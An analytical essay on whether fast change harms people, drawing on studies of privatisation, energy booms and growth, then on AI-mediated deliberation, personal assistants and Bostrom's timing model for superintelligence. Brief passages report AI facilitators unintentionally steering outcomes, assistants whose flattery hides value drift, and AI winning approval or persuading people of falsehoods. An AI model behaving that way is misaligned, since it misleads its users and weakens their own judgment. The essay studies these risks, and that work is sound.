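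Other researchers reanalysed the figures and disagreed. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, concluded that closer analysis did not support the claim. Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, recalculated which countries had privatised and when, allowed a short delay before a policy could affect deaths, and allowed each country its own long-run trend in mortality. Any one of these changes greatly weakened the link between privatisation and mortality, and any two reduced it to zero or reversed it, according to UW–Madison, where Gehlbach worked. Earle and Gehlbach also found no sign that privatisation raised mortality across Russia's regions, and little support for the idea that privatisation affected mortality through unemployment.

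The World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* recounts *The Economist*'s objection that Poland had gone through "shock therapy" without Russia's rise in deaths. Poland freed its prices almost overnight in January 1990 but sold its large firms slowly, so its experience is evidence against a general fear of fast reform but provides little evidence about fast privatisation. The Czech Republic is a better test because it gave away much of its industry through vouchers within a few years. The table compares male life expectancy in these two countries and two former Soviet republics, using national statistics.

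| Country | Privatisation of large firms | Male life expectancy, 1990 | Male life expectancy, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Fast | 64 | 58 |
| Belarus | Slow | 66 | 63 |
| Czech Republic | Fast | 68 | 70 |
| Poland | Slow | 66 | 68 |

Male life expectancy fell in Russia and Belarus and rose in Poland and the Czech Republic. The pace of privatisation made no visible difference between the two Central European countries. It may have mattered between Russia and Belarus, but male life expectancy fell by three years in Belarus even though the country privatised very little. Much of the damage in the former Soviet Union had other causes. The state had collapsed, trade between the republics had broken down, and vodka had become much cheaper. The political scientist Daniel Treisman considers cheaper vodka the main cause of the extra deaths. Slow reform didn't protect incomes either. Ukraine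 freed prices and privatised later than Poland, and lost more than half its output during the 1990s.

To hold most of these differences constant, Azarova, Irdam and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns*, later compared 20 Russian towns that each depended on one big employer. In ten of them, at least 90% of the employer's shares had passed into private hands within two years. In the other ten, less than half had changed hands this way in any two-year period. The researchers matched the towns on their population, death rates, wages, health care and pollution at the start. Interviewers then asked about 14,000 residents when their parents, siblings and partners had died.

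Between 1992 and 1998, men of working age were 13% more likely to die in the fast towns, with a wide margin of error from 1% to 26%. This estimate accounts for differences in age, education, work, marriage, poverty, drinking and smoking. Two checks support the result. Death rates in the two sets of towns had been similar from 1985 to 1991, before privatisation began, and residents' relatives who had spent most of the 1990s elsewhere showed no such difference. Estimated death rates for women were also higher in the fast towns, but the differences were mostly too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

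This is the best direct evidence that the speed of change can cause deaths, but it has two main weaknesses. The slow towns may have ended up with less privatisation in total, so the comparison could partly reflect the amount of change rather than its speed. A follow-up on drinking also gave mixed results. *Hazardous alcohol consumption in slow- and fast-privatized Russian industrial towns* (Gugushvili, Azarova and colleagues, 2024) added ten more towns, five of them with several industries. Among those five, men in the fast towns had about three times the odds of regularly drinking homemade alcohol. Among the one-company towns, where the excess deaths had appeared, men in the fast towns drank no more of it than men in the slow ones, and perhaps less. If fast privatisation did kill men in those towns, it may not have done so mainly through dangerous drinking.

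The loss of factory-run services also seems a plausible cause of the excess male deaths. Soviet factories often ran their towns' housing, clinics and nurseries. New owners dropped these services and left them to local councils that lacked the money to run them. With ten years' notice, a council might have found the money or someone else to do the work. But if it had stayed just as poor, the clinic would only have closed later. The excess in male deaths was also at least as large from 1999 to 2006 as before, which looks more like a lasting loss than a temporary effect of adjustment.

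### After the boom

Small towns near a new mine or power station can grow suddenly without any collapse of the state. In the 1970s the psychologist ElDean Kohrs described drunkenness, depression, delinquency and divorce in Gillette, Wyoming, a fast-growing coal town. "Gillette syndrome" became a standard warning about energy booms. In 1982 the sociologist Kenneth Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed the research behind this warning and found much of it anecdotal, with few measurements from before the boom and few comparisons with other towns.

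Smith, Krannich and Hunter's *Growth, Decline, Stability, and Disruption* (2001) used surveys repeated over many years in four rural communities in Utah and Wyoming. Three had gone through energy booms of different sizes, while Tremonton, Utah, had stayed fairly stable. Several measures of social well-being fell during the booms but recovered afterwards. A later study found the same pattern in Delta, Utah, where workers had arrived in the 1980s to build a huge coal-fired power station.

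Residents had often welcomed the jobs, so this is a small example of people getting what they wanted and being less content for a while. Growth also brought crowded schools, high rents and many young men who did not plan to stay. A town that took in as many newcomers over thirty years could have built houses first and got to know them gradually, so speed probably caused some of the strain.

The recovery is encouraging, with two reservations. First, surveys of a town miss people who moved away because they hated what it had become. New residents similarly account for part of the recovery in American towns that lost factories to Chinese imports. Second, well-being recovered after construction had finished and the population had stopped rising sharply. If waves of change kept coming for twenty years, people might have no quiet period in which to recover.

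### Growth and life satisfaction

Surveys from many countries seem to show that growth itself makes people less content. In 2008 the economist Angus Deaton analysed the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. People in richer countries placed themselves higher, but among countries with the same income, people in those that had recently grown faster placed themselves lower. Carol Graham and Eduardo Lora found much the same and called it the paradox of unhappy growth.

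The finding compares countries at the same present income, which makes fast growth look bad whenever satisfaction depends partly on what people earned in the past. Suppose two countries both have incomes of $20,000 a head, but ten years ago one had $10,000 and the other $18,000. The country that grew faster has had less time to build good houses and hospitals and to save, so its people may well be less satisfied today. Yet growth need not have harmed them, and they would probably be worse off still if income had stayed at $10,000. To find out whether fast growth itself does harm, researchers need to follow countries as they grow.

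Researchers disagree about whether economic growth makes people happier. In 1974 Richard Easterlin argued that although rich people are happier than poor people in the same country, rising national income does little for happiness over time. In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this with much more data, finding that satisfaction rises by about the same amount with each doubling of income, whether they compared people, countries or the same country at different dates. Easterlin replied that part of the apparent gain over time came from former communist countries recovering from a collapse. The two sides mostly disagree about growth's long-term effect on happiness, and a country could end up happier even if the years of fastest change were miserable.

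China is the most interesting case because its economy grew enormously without the state collapsing. *China's life satisfaction, 1990–2010* (2012), by Easterlin and three colleagues, draws on several series of surveys. In the longest, average satisfaction on a ten-point scale fell from 7.3 in 1990 to 6.5 in 2001, then rose to 6.8 in 2007. Average consumption roughly quadrupled over the two decades, but people were no more satisfied at the end than at the beginning, and possibly less. The poorest third became less satisfied, while the richest third became slightly more so.

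Stevenson and Wolfers had already warned that some early surveys in poor countries, including China's in 1990, interviewed too many educated city-dwellers. If those people were unusually content, the sampling explains part of the later fall. Easterlin and colleagues accepted that the early sample was mostly urban, but pointed out that other surveys also showed a low point in the early 2000s.

If the fall in satisfaction was real, the speed of growth is a poor explanation for it. The economy grew by about 8% a year around 2000, when satisfaction was lowest, and by more than 10% a year from 2003 to 2007, when satisfaction was recovering. Job losses match the timing better. State firms had guaranteed urban workers employment for life, usually with housing, health care and a pension. From the mid-1990s they dismissed tens of millions of people, who lost these benefits along with their jobs, and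 the government took years to provide much of a replacement. Easterlin and colleagues attribute the fall to unemployment, the loss of this safety net and growing inequality.

Durkheim would add that people's standards rise with their neighbours' fortunes, so someone whose income doubled while a cousin's grew tenfold might report being less satisfied. That probably happened too, but it results from unequal gains, which a slower boom could also have produced.

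### What lottery winners can and cannot test

Lotteries help isolate the effects of sudden wealth because winners are chosen at random and the rest of society stays the same. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They compared winners of large prizes with people who had had the same chance of winning them.

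Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The difference was small, about 0.04 standard deviations for each $100,000 won, and the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller still. An earlier Swedish study, which Cesarini also led, found that winners typically cut their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize.

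So a sudden gain need not leave a person unable to tell what to want. This is evidence against a simple version of Durkheim's theory, in which money itself removes the limits on desire. It is almost no evidence against his actual theory. A Swedish nurse who wins the lottery still knows what nurses earn, when people retire, and what her friends would find extravagant. Durkheim was worried about what happens when everyone's position changes together and people can no longer rely on these shared expectations. No lottery can test that, because it would have to give all Swedes prizes of very different sizes at once and change house prices in the process.

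### How far the past reaches

None of these transitions comes close to a century of progress in ten years. By Maddison's estimates, British income per head grew to about four and a half times its starting level during the twentieth century. The same rise in a decade would take growth of about 16% a year. South Korea's income per head roughly doubled in its fastest decade.

South Korea was also catching up. Its people adopted cars, antibiotics and contraceptives that other countries had lived with for decades, along with existing traffic laws and medical guidelines. The forecasts for AI include inventions that nobody has lived with. In that respect, even if AI progress is slower than forecast, it could be harder to handle than South Korea's boom.

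We also can't extrapolate from these cases to a tenfold acceleration. The harm from speed could rise steadily, or stay small up to some point and then become severe, and the cases differ in too many other ways to show which. The Russian estimate of 13% compares firms sold in two years with firms sold more gradually, so we can't infer from it what would happen if every firm, school and hospital changed that fast.

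The cases are more useful as a guide to where harm might appear. In Russia's company towns, China's cities and South Korea's families, people lost something they relied on, such as a factory clinic, a job for life or grown-up children living nearby, before anything replaced it. The Swedish lottery winners lost no such support and did well. This pattern comes from a handful of well-known examples, so it is only a hypothesis, but it can be tested. If it holds, a cure for dementia, which would leave clinics, pensions and families in place, should disturb people less than equally fast automation in a country like the United States, where more than 150 million people get health insurance through an employer.

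Several of these places also had help from others that were changing more slowly. Western governments cancelled half of what Poland owed them, the International Monetary Fund arranged a rescue loan for South Korea in 1997, and a boomtown could recruit teachers from the next county. If AI sped up change everywhere, money might be easier to find than it was for any of these places. But a country that ran short of experienced judges or pension officials could not recruit them from neighbours with the same shortage.

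## Whether AI can speed up adaptation too

Such a country might need fewer judges and pension officials if AI could do part of their work. This also suggests a reply to the broader worry about speed. If AI speeds up forecasting, lawmaking, retraining and public debate as much as it speeds up research, laws and habits can keep up with medicine.

Something like this has happened in mathematics, where software for checking proofs improved within months of the surge in new results. Some kinds of adaptation might speed up more than research. Wei Dai, who worried in 2018 that technology would outrun people's values, has since suggested that AI could accelerate philosophy and strategic thinking more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments.

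How much AI can speed up adaptation depends on the task. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to become better than the best human forecasters and to earn trust by making predictions that people can check. That would work well for next month's tax receipts. But the finance minister in the imaginary country most needs to know how long treated people will live, and it would take forty years to check a forecast that today's 80-year-olds will reach 120. Similarly, an AI tutor might teach a displaced clerk anatomy in half the usual time, but a hospital would still want to watch her with patients before employing her as a nurse.

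### Which problems can wait for better AI?

Some people who expect superintelligent AI think the only problem that needs work now is making sure the AI does what people want, because it can then solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, someone who spends a year looking for new drugs by hand will have added little if AI can soon search thousands of times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, because they expect the technology to arrive late.

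Other problems will probably arrive before the AI that could solve them. AI could distort public debate before any system is good enough to help govern it. A politician or company might use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then own the more capable AI that came next.

Some problems that arrive late also have to be dealt with early. Rules can last a long time once countries adopt them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major agreement on outer space stayed almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Treaties take years to negotiate, and people take years to learn enough to make good decisions, however clever their advisers are. A president elected just before a fast transition might still be in office when it ends.

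Agreement can also be easier before anyone knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of ending up with all the power that AI brings. It would probably prefer a guaranteed 20% share, since the first fifth is worth much more to it than the last. Its rivals may feel the same, so they can all agree to share. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to share.

Sometimes people can postpone the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing not to send probes to other stars for now, so that people can use better AI to decide how to share what the probes would find.

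This gives the imaginary country a rough way to sort its questions. It could leave the exact formula for pension contributions to later AI, because a government can change a formula every year. A law that ties the retirement age to life expectancy would be easier to pass before the treatment arrives, while workers don't know how much longer they will live. The rule on judges appointed for life can't wait either, since every new appointment gives another judge a reason to oppose changing it.

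The sorting depends on guessing the order in which problems and solutions will arrive, which could easily be wrong. Help may also not reach the people who need it. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best AI models available to everyone else. Politicians may also ignore good advice. They can already consult impartial experts, but often choose advisers who are loyal or share their ideology.

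### Fifteen minutes to find common ground

Researchers have tested AI most directly on public deliberation, which is usually slow and expensive. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which more than 5,700 people in Britain took part, using a system called the Habermas Machine. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people would reach agreement if they could reason together under ideal conditions.

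The system worked with small groups, usually of five. Each member privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model then drafted many statements that the group might accept, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system ran a simulated election with the predicted rankings to choose which statements to show the members. They ranked those statements themselves and criticised the winner, and the system used their criticisms to write a new version. Each question took about fifteen minutes.

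Tessler and colleagues had one member in each of 75 groups act as mediator, with training and the promise of a bonus for writing popular statements. The rest of the group preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. In other groups, the larger side's lead on a question grew by about eight percentage points on average after the machine's mediation, which means people had moved closer to agreement. The lead did not grow when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

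The machine achieved this without ignoring minorities, who made up 29% of their groups on average and had about that much weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But much of the benefit may come from the procedure rather than the AI, because groups converged about as much when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

The machine's clearest advantage was that it wrote a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needed several minutes. But people still have to write, read and think. If a human mediator takes five minutes of a twenty-minute discussion, a machine that takes no time makes the discussion only a quarter shorter. *Habermolt* (2026) also argues that AI speeds up the mediator but participation still depends on human attention. However, thousands of groups could meet at once, as with extra committees. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*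 (2026) argues that each additional participant would cost little, and that AI could also translate and simplify what people write.

Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023, with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. They met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions, including the retirement age. On five of the questions, there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not move. Participants heard no expert testimony, as they would in a normal assembly, and the machine could not check facts. The results show that people can move closer together in an hour, but the researchers measured opinions just before and just after the discussions, so we don't know whether the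 change lasted.

Conversations can improve without changing anyone's mind. An earlier trial, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), gave people an AI assistant that suggested how to reword their messages during political arguments online. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents speak, but their views on policy stayed the same.

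### The facilitator people liked

A later test of live discussion had less encouraging results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three held five-minute discussions to divide real donations among charities. In the main comparison, with 675 people, every group had one round without a facilitator and two with AI facilitators that worked in different ways.

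The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but there was little room to, since half the groups already scored above 91 out of 100 after their first discussion. People still preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everybody. In the transcripts, however, members' shares of the conversation were about as unequal as before.

The facilitators also changed where the money went, although nobody had told them to favour or oppose any charity. One of them reduced the average share for the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points compared with unaided discussion. Parisi and colleagues think this happened because the facilitators kept repeating participants' proposals, which could make an unusual one seem more important.

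There was no correct way to divide the money, so this doesn't mean the groups chose badly. But a government that held thousands of AI-assisted meetings about pensions might end up with a different policy because of how the software summarised the discussion, and asking people whether the process felt fair would not reveal the problem. The results may depend heavily on the design, because these facilitators were ordinary commercial models with written instructions, whereas Tessler and colleagues had trained theirs for the task and let people criticise its statements in private.

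### Fifty thousand responses in two hours

The British government already uses an AI tool, Consult, to sort written responses to public consultations into themes. In 2025 Consult analysed more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, according to Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*. That review informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements* reports that the sorting took two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking it.

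The tool seems to sort about as well as people do. The government compared the tool's choices with those of human reviewers, using a score on which 1 means perfect agreement. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the reviewers, who scored 0.74 against one another, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. These are the government's figures for its own product. Consult still had a waiting list in July 2026, and the government planned to offer it across departments in 2027, according to the UK government's *Consult* (2026).

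AI can now sort consultation responses into themes in about a day instead of weeks, a speedup as large as those in most forecasts for research. But sorting is only one stage of making a law. The public still had eight weeks to respond to the water review, and ministers need an Act of Parliament to abolish a regulator. The government also has to decide which responses should count for most. And AI can add to the work, because a campaign group could use it to write 50,000 responses, much as people have flooded volunteer programmers with worthless reports of security flaws.

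### An assistant that remembers

People might also use AI to adapt in private, by asking a personal assistant what to do. But an assistant learns what its user wants mainly from what they wanted before. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (July 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind modelled what could happen if conditions kept changing.

The model represents a person's values as a point, V. A second point, E, marks the values that best suit present conditions, and a third, M, is the assistant's picture of the person's values. At each step, the person learns from experience, which moves V towards E at a rate w. She also talks to the assistant, which pulls V towards M at a rate α (alpha). The paper calls α "alignment strength", but in effect it measures the assistant's influence. The assistant also updates M towards V at a rate λ (lambda).

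Suppose E moves at a steady speed v. Without an assistant, the person ends up a constant distance behind it:

v/w.

This is the same kind of lag as in the two-clock model. With an assistant, the lag becomes

v(α + λ)/(λw).

The second lag is larger because M, the assistant's picture of the person, is always out of date. M can keep moving at speed v only by staying v/λ behind her, and this gap pulls her back by αv/λ at every step. She falls further behind E until the pull of experience is strong enough to offset the pull from M.

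The defaults are w = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1 and v = 0.002. In the simulations, E wanders at random, but the table treats it as moving steadily in one direction. The last column shows how well a person's values fit her conditions, which the model calculates as e^(−2d²) for a lag of d. A fit of 1 is perfect.

| Speed of change, v | Assistant | Lag | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | No | 0.04 | 0.997 |
| 0.002 | Yes | 0.08 | 0.987 |
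| 0.02 | No | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 0.02 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.28 |

The assistant doubles the lag at either speed. This barely affects the fit when conditions change slowly, but affects it greatly when they change ten times faster. An assistant that seems harmless now could therefore do real damage in a fast transition without working any differently. A lag of 0.8 is as large as the sudden shock that Tomašev and colleagues use in one simulation to test how well people recover. They chose how to calculate fit rather than measuring it, so the table illustrates a possible danger but doesn't estimate its size.

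The person might not notice anything wrong. At the slower speed, the assistant's picture of her values is only 0.02 behind them, so it seems to understand her well, even though both are further than that behind the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. Flattery would make it worse by hiding even the small gap.

The proposed remedy is an assistant that adapts. When a person's values no longer fit her conditions, the assistant's influence α falls, and it recovers once she has caught up. As α falls, the rate λ rises so that the assistant learns her new values quickly. If only α falls, M still reflects the old conditions and pulls her back toward them later.

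In the last row of the table, updating the assistant ten times faster (making λ ten times larger) cuts the lag from 0.8 to 0.44, but no value of λ can bring it below 0.4, the lag without an assistant. To do better, AI would have to raise w, the rate at which people learn from experience. If w became ten times larger, the lag would fall to 0.08 even with the default assistant. The hope that AI will speed up adaptation is largely a hope that it will raise w. The model gives no evidence for or against this, because its assistants can only pull people towards their past.

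Another assumption in the model is that the environment determines which values are best. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this could be wrong if conditions changed for the worse, for example if human rights eroded, and that holding on to older values might then protect people. Suppose the imaginary country found it convenient to stop caring for its 100-year-olds, and people who went along did better. In the model, a family that kept caring for its great-grandmother would be badly adapted. An adaptive assistant would then weaken the family's attachment to its old values when it mattered most. The assistant would also have to work out which values suit the new conditions, and the researchers accept that in practice it could rely only on indirect signs.

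### When values move too easily

The opposite danger is that AI changes people's values too much. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64% of the time when it had basic demographic information about its opponents. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that people's views on policy shifted when they wrote with a language model that favoured one side. Neither result shows a change in values, since someone can change her mind about a policy and still care about the same things. But a personal assistant would know much more about its user than basic demographics, and it could keep raising a question such as inheritance for years.

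Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was a good use of persuasion, because the evidence was against the conspiracy theories. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that AI could also persuade people of falsehoods, and that people might protect themselves by distrusting every argument from AI, including the good ones. That would protect their values from manipulation, but AI could then do little to help them adapt.

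Dai and MacAskill have argued about whether AI could solve this kind of problem. MacAskill wants people to prepare AI systems to work on such questions months earlier than they otherwise would, and to make sure that leaders listen to the results. Dai replied that this could backfire, because people have only their own judgment to assess progress on these questions, and AI may find it easier to win their approval than to make real progress. Dai also asked what should happen if leaders can't or shouldn't trust the results. A reliable defence against manipulation might require a much better understanding of how philosophical reasoning works, which Dai thinks could take decades.

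Dai's objection is strongest for questions whose answers can't be checked independently. Software can check a mathematical proof regardless of how persuasive it sounds, but no such check exists for what parents who live to 120 owe their children. Human advisers can also be persuasive when they are wrong, so a fair comparison would set AI advice against the advice people get now, which often comes from someone with an interest in the answer. The scale of AI advice adds another risk. Ten million people who ask the same model about inheritance may all make the same mistake, whereas if they asked their friends, the friends would make many different mistakes, some of which would cancel out.

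### Reached with AI, or reached by AI

Suppose an AI system read everything ever written on the subject and concluded that parents should hand over half their property at 90. It might be right, and people can sensibly follow advice they don't understand, as patients often do. The country would then have a reliable adviser, but not a settled judgment, which people could confidently apply to new cases themselves. If a couple remarried at 95 and the system had not considered such a case, people would have to ask it again.

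A judgment that people reach with AI's help, however, can still be settled. People have always formed their views with help from newspapers, priests and friends. Whether a view is settled depends on whether they would have reached much the same view with a different helper, and whether they can defend it without one.

Researchers could test this by giving several thousand people the same facts about a question, then randomly assigning them to discuss it with one of several AI models, with a human mediator, or with no mediator. If their conclusions depended heavily on the mediator, as the donations to some charities did in Parisi and colleagues' experiment, they would not be settled. An AI system could then give each person the best case against her new view. She would also have to apply that view, without help, to cases she had not discussed. A view that nothing could change would fail too,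 so the researchers should check that she revised it when an important fact changed.

The models might all have learned the same bias from similar text, so agreement between them would not be enough, and the test also needs groups without AI. Passing these checks would show only that people kept the view after hearing arguments about it. To find out whether they would keep it after more time and experience, the researchers would need to interview them repeatedly over several years, preferably after some had faced the question in their own families.

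AI could speed up most of the early checks. A country might run them in a month and learn which of its citizens' new opinions depended on the software that helped form them. The later interviews would take as long as ever, but researchers don't have to wait for a new treatment before starting them. They could ask the members of the 2023 virtual assembly about prisons again, along with similar people who never took part, and see how much of the rise from 60% to 75% has lasted.

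## Choosing a pace when delay and haste both cost

If the imaginary country's government wanted to know its citizens' settled view on inheritance before approving the new treatment, it might have to wait five years for the interviews. In that time, the treatment could have prevented about 1.25 million deaths. Anyone who argues for going slowly has to explain why the extra time is worth that many deaths.

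### What a year of delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, or about 62 million a year. The World Health Organization estimates that malaria alone killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa. According to the United Nations, 4.8 million children under five died from all causes in 2023. By the World Bank's count, about 800 million people were living on less than three dollars a day in 2025.

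If AI could prevent even a tenth of all deaths, reaching that point a year later would mean about six million more deaths. Amodei mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

A year's pause in AI development would probably do much less harm than that. Many people who die of malaria lack bed nets, vaccines and clinics that already exist, and better AI would help them only indirectly. Medical research would also continue during a pause with today's AI systems, though without the extra help of better ones. Still, a hundredth of all deaths is more than 600,000 people a year, and few of the harms from adjusting to earlier transitions were as bad.

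### Heart surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom uses deaths like these to argue against long delays in building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Some critics compare building it to Russian roulette, but he compares it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die of the disease without it.

In his simplest calculation, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years instead. If launching it has a probability x of immediately killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. This limit depends heavily on how long people would live if the launch succeeded. If they had 60 years left instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

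People can also wait while researchers make the launch safer. In a simplified version of Bostrom's timing model, m is the yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes, 1/40, and L is the 1,400 years that people can expect after success. Safety work reduces the risk of disaster, P, at a steady rate r. Waiting is worthwhile as long as P is higher than

(m − 1/L)/(m + r).

The table applies this to a launch that would start with a 50% risk of killing everyone.

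| Risk falls each year by | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very slowly, people die while they wait and gain little from waiting, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his fuller analysis, where the best wait is usually under ten years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

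These results count only the interests of people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk of extinction, since extinction would prevent all of them from existing. In his online note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that judging the best timeline, all things considered, would require considering factors the paper leaves out. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is old enough to have a personal interest in faster cures, but he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

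The bad outcome in Bostrom's model is that everyone dies. Trouble with pensions or careers is far less serious, so someone who accepts his reasoning should be willing to put up with a lot of it for a longer life. But in the model, superintelligence arrives at a single moment and improves people's lives at once, with no transition, so the model is little help in deciding how fast hospitals, firms and laws should change afterwards.

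### Is there anything special about the present pace?

People may also dislike faster change simply because they are used to the present pace. In 2006 Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* for this kind of *status quo bias*. Someone who thinks raising some quantity would be bad should consider whether lowering it would be bad too. If so, they need to explain why the present level is close to the best. If they can't, they may be favouring it only because it is familiar.

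Someone who opposes medical progress at ten times the present pace can ask whether a tenth of the present pace would be better. Few people would want cancer research to slow down that much. But nobody chose the present pace, which depends on research budgets, the number of scientists and the difficulty of biology, so it is very unlikely to be the best one.

Transition costs can be a good answer to the reversal test. Driving on the left is no better than driving on the right, but a country that drives on the left would have to rebuild junctions and replace buses to switch. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of reason, but note that a one-time cost must be weighed against benefits that may last indefinitely.

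They also offer a *double reversal test* to help show whether the transition costs are large enough to matter. Suppose a shortage of scientists is about to halve the pace of medical research, and a country uses AI to maintain the pace. Ten years later there are enough scientists again, so research will run at twice the old pace unless the country gives up the AI. If almost everyone would keep the AI, they had little reason to oppose doubling the pace in the first place.

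The reversal test works less well for the pace of research than for a choice like which side of the road to drive on, because a faster pace brings new things to adjust to every year. A voter could consistently welcome research at twice the present pace and reject it at ten times the pace, if the difficulty of adjusting rises steeply enough. The test gives a reason to distrust anyone who thinks the present pace is exactly right, but choosing a better one requires comparing the harms of delay and haste.

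### How long should a change take?

Suppose the benefits of a change arrive only when it is complete, so each year it takes costs d. Suppose also that adjustment costs A/T in all when the change takes T years, as it does if the yearly cost rises with the square of speed. The total cost is

dT + A/T,

and it is lowest when T = √(A/d). With A at 400 and d at 4, the results are as follows.

| Years taken | Cost of delay | Cost of adjustment | Total |
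|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Ten years is best, but taking five or twenty adds only 25% to the total cost. Because the best length of time depends on the square root of A, a minister who overestimates A fourfold will take only twice as long as they should. So a rough estimate may be good enough, as long as the costs follow this formula.

Other assumptions about these costs give different answers. If the benefits arrive steadily during the change instead of all at the end, delay costs half as much and the best duration is about 14 years. If the total adjustment cost is the same at any speed, the change should happen as fast as possible. If the yearly adjustment cost rises with the cube of speed, and adjusting to a ten-year change still costs 40, the best duration is nearly 13 years. A threshold is the most awkward case. If adjustment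 costs nothing over eight years or more but is ruinous over seven, the best duration is eight years, but a government that doesn't know where the threshold lies should allow extra time.

The formula also shows how harmful adjustment would have to be to justify delaying a cure. In the imaginary country, 250,000 people die for each year the treatment is delayed. Introducing it over ten years would be best only if A equaled 25 million lives. Adjustment would then do as much harm as 2.5 million deaths, even when spread over ten years. Trouble with pensions and inheritance could hardly be that bad in a country of 60 million people.

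Reducing A is better than slowing down, if a government can do it. If a law that ties the retirement age to life expectancy cut A from 400 to 100, the best duration would fall from ten years to five, and the lowest possible total cost would fall from 80 to 40.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

In the model, adjustment is a burden from which people recover, but some decisions are harder to recover from. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that if a choice can't be undone and people may learn more about it later, waiting has value, even for someone who isn't averse to risk. For example, an old forest can't be put back once it is felled, so leaving it standing this year keeps open the choice of whether to fell it next year.

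Suppose an irreversible choice has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −12. Its expected value is 1.2 (6 − 4.8), so a government that had to decide today should go ahead. If the government waits until it knows which outcome it would get, it can go ahead only in the good case. Waiting is therefore worth 6 minus the loss from delay, which makes it the better choice if that loss is less than 4.8.

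The value of waiting depends on how much people learn. If the government waits for a study that gives the right answer only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 3.84 before subtracting the loss from delay, and it is better than acting now only if that loss is less than 2.64. If people would learn nothing, any loss from delay makes waiting worse than acting now. The value of waiting also depends on how hard the choice is to reverse. If the government could undo a bad result and end up only 2 worse off than before, acting now would be worth 5.2, and waiting would be better only if the loss from delay were less than 0.8.

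This gives a government a reason to treat the parts of a rapid transition differently. Doctors can usually stop prescribing a drug that turns out to be harmful, though they may not be able to reverse the harm already done. Heritable genetic changes that parents give a whole generation of children are much harder to undo, so they deserve a longer wait, perhaps until better AI can help predict their effects. But deaths during the wait are irreversible too, so irreversibility alone doesn't favour delay.

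### Two economic models of slower adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each of many sectors can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology might cause a disaster that would damage the sectors using it, and some sectors could not easily switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that there won't be one.

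Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would cause a disaster once every five years on average. After five years without one, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 27%, and after ten years to 12%. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and speeding up later.

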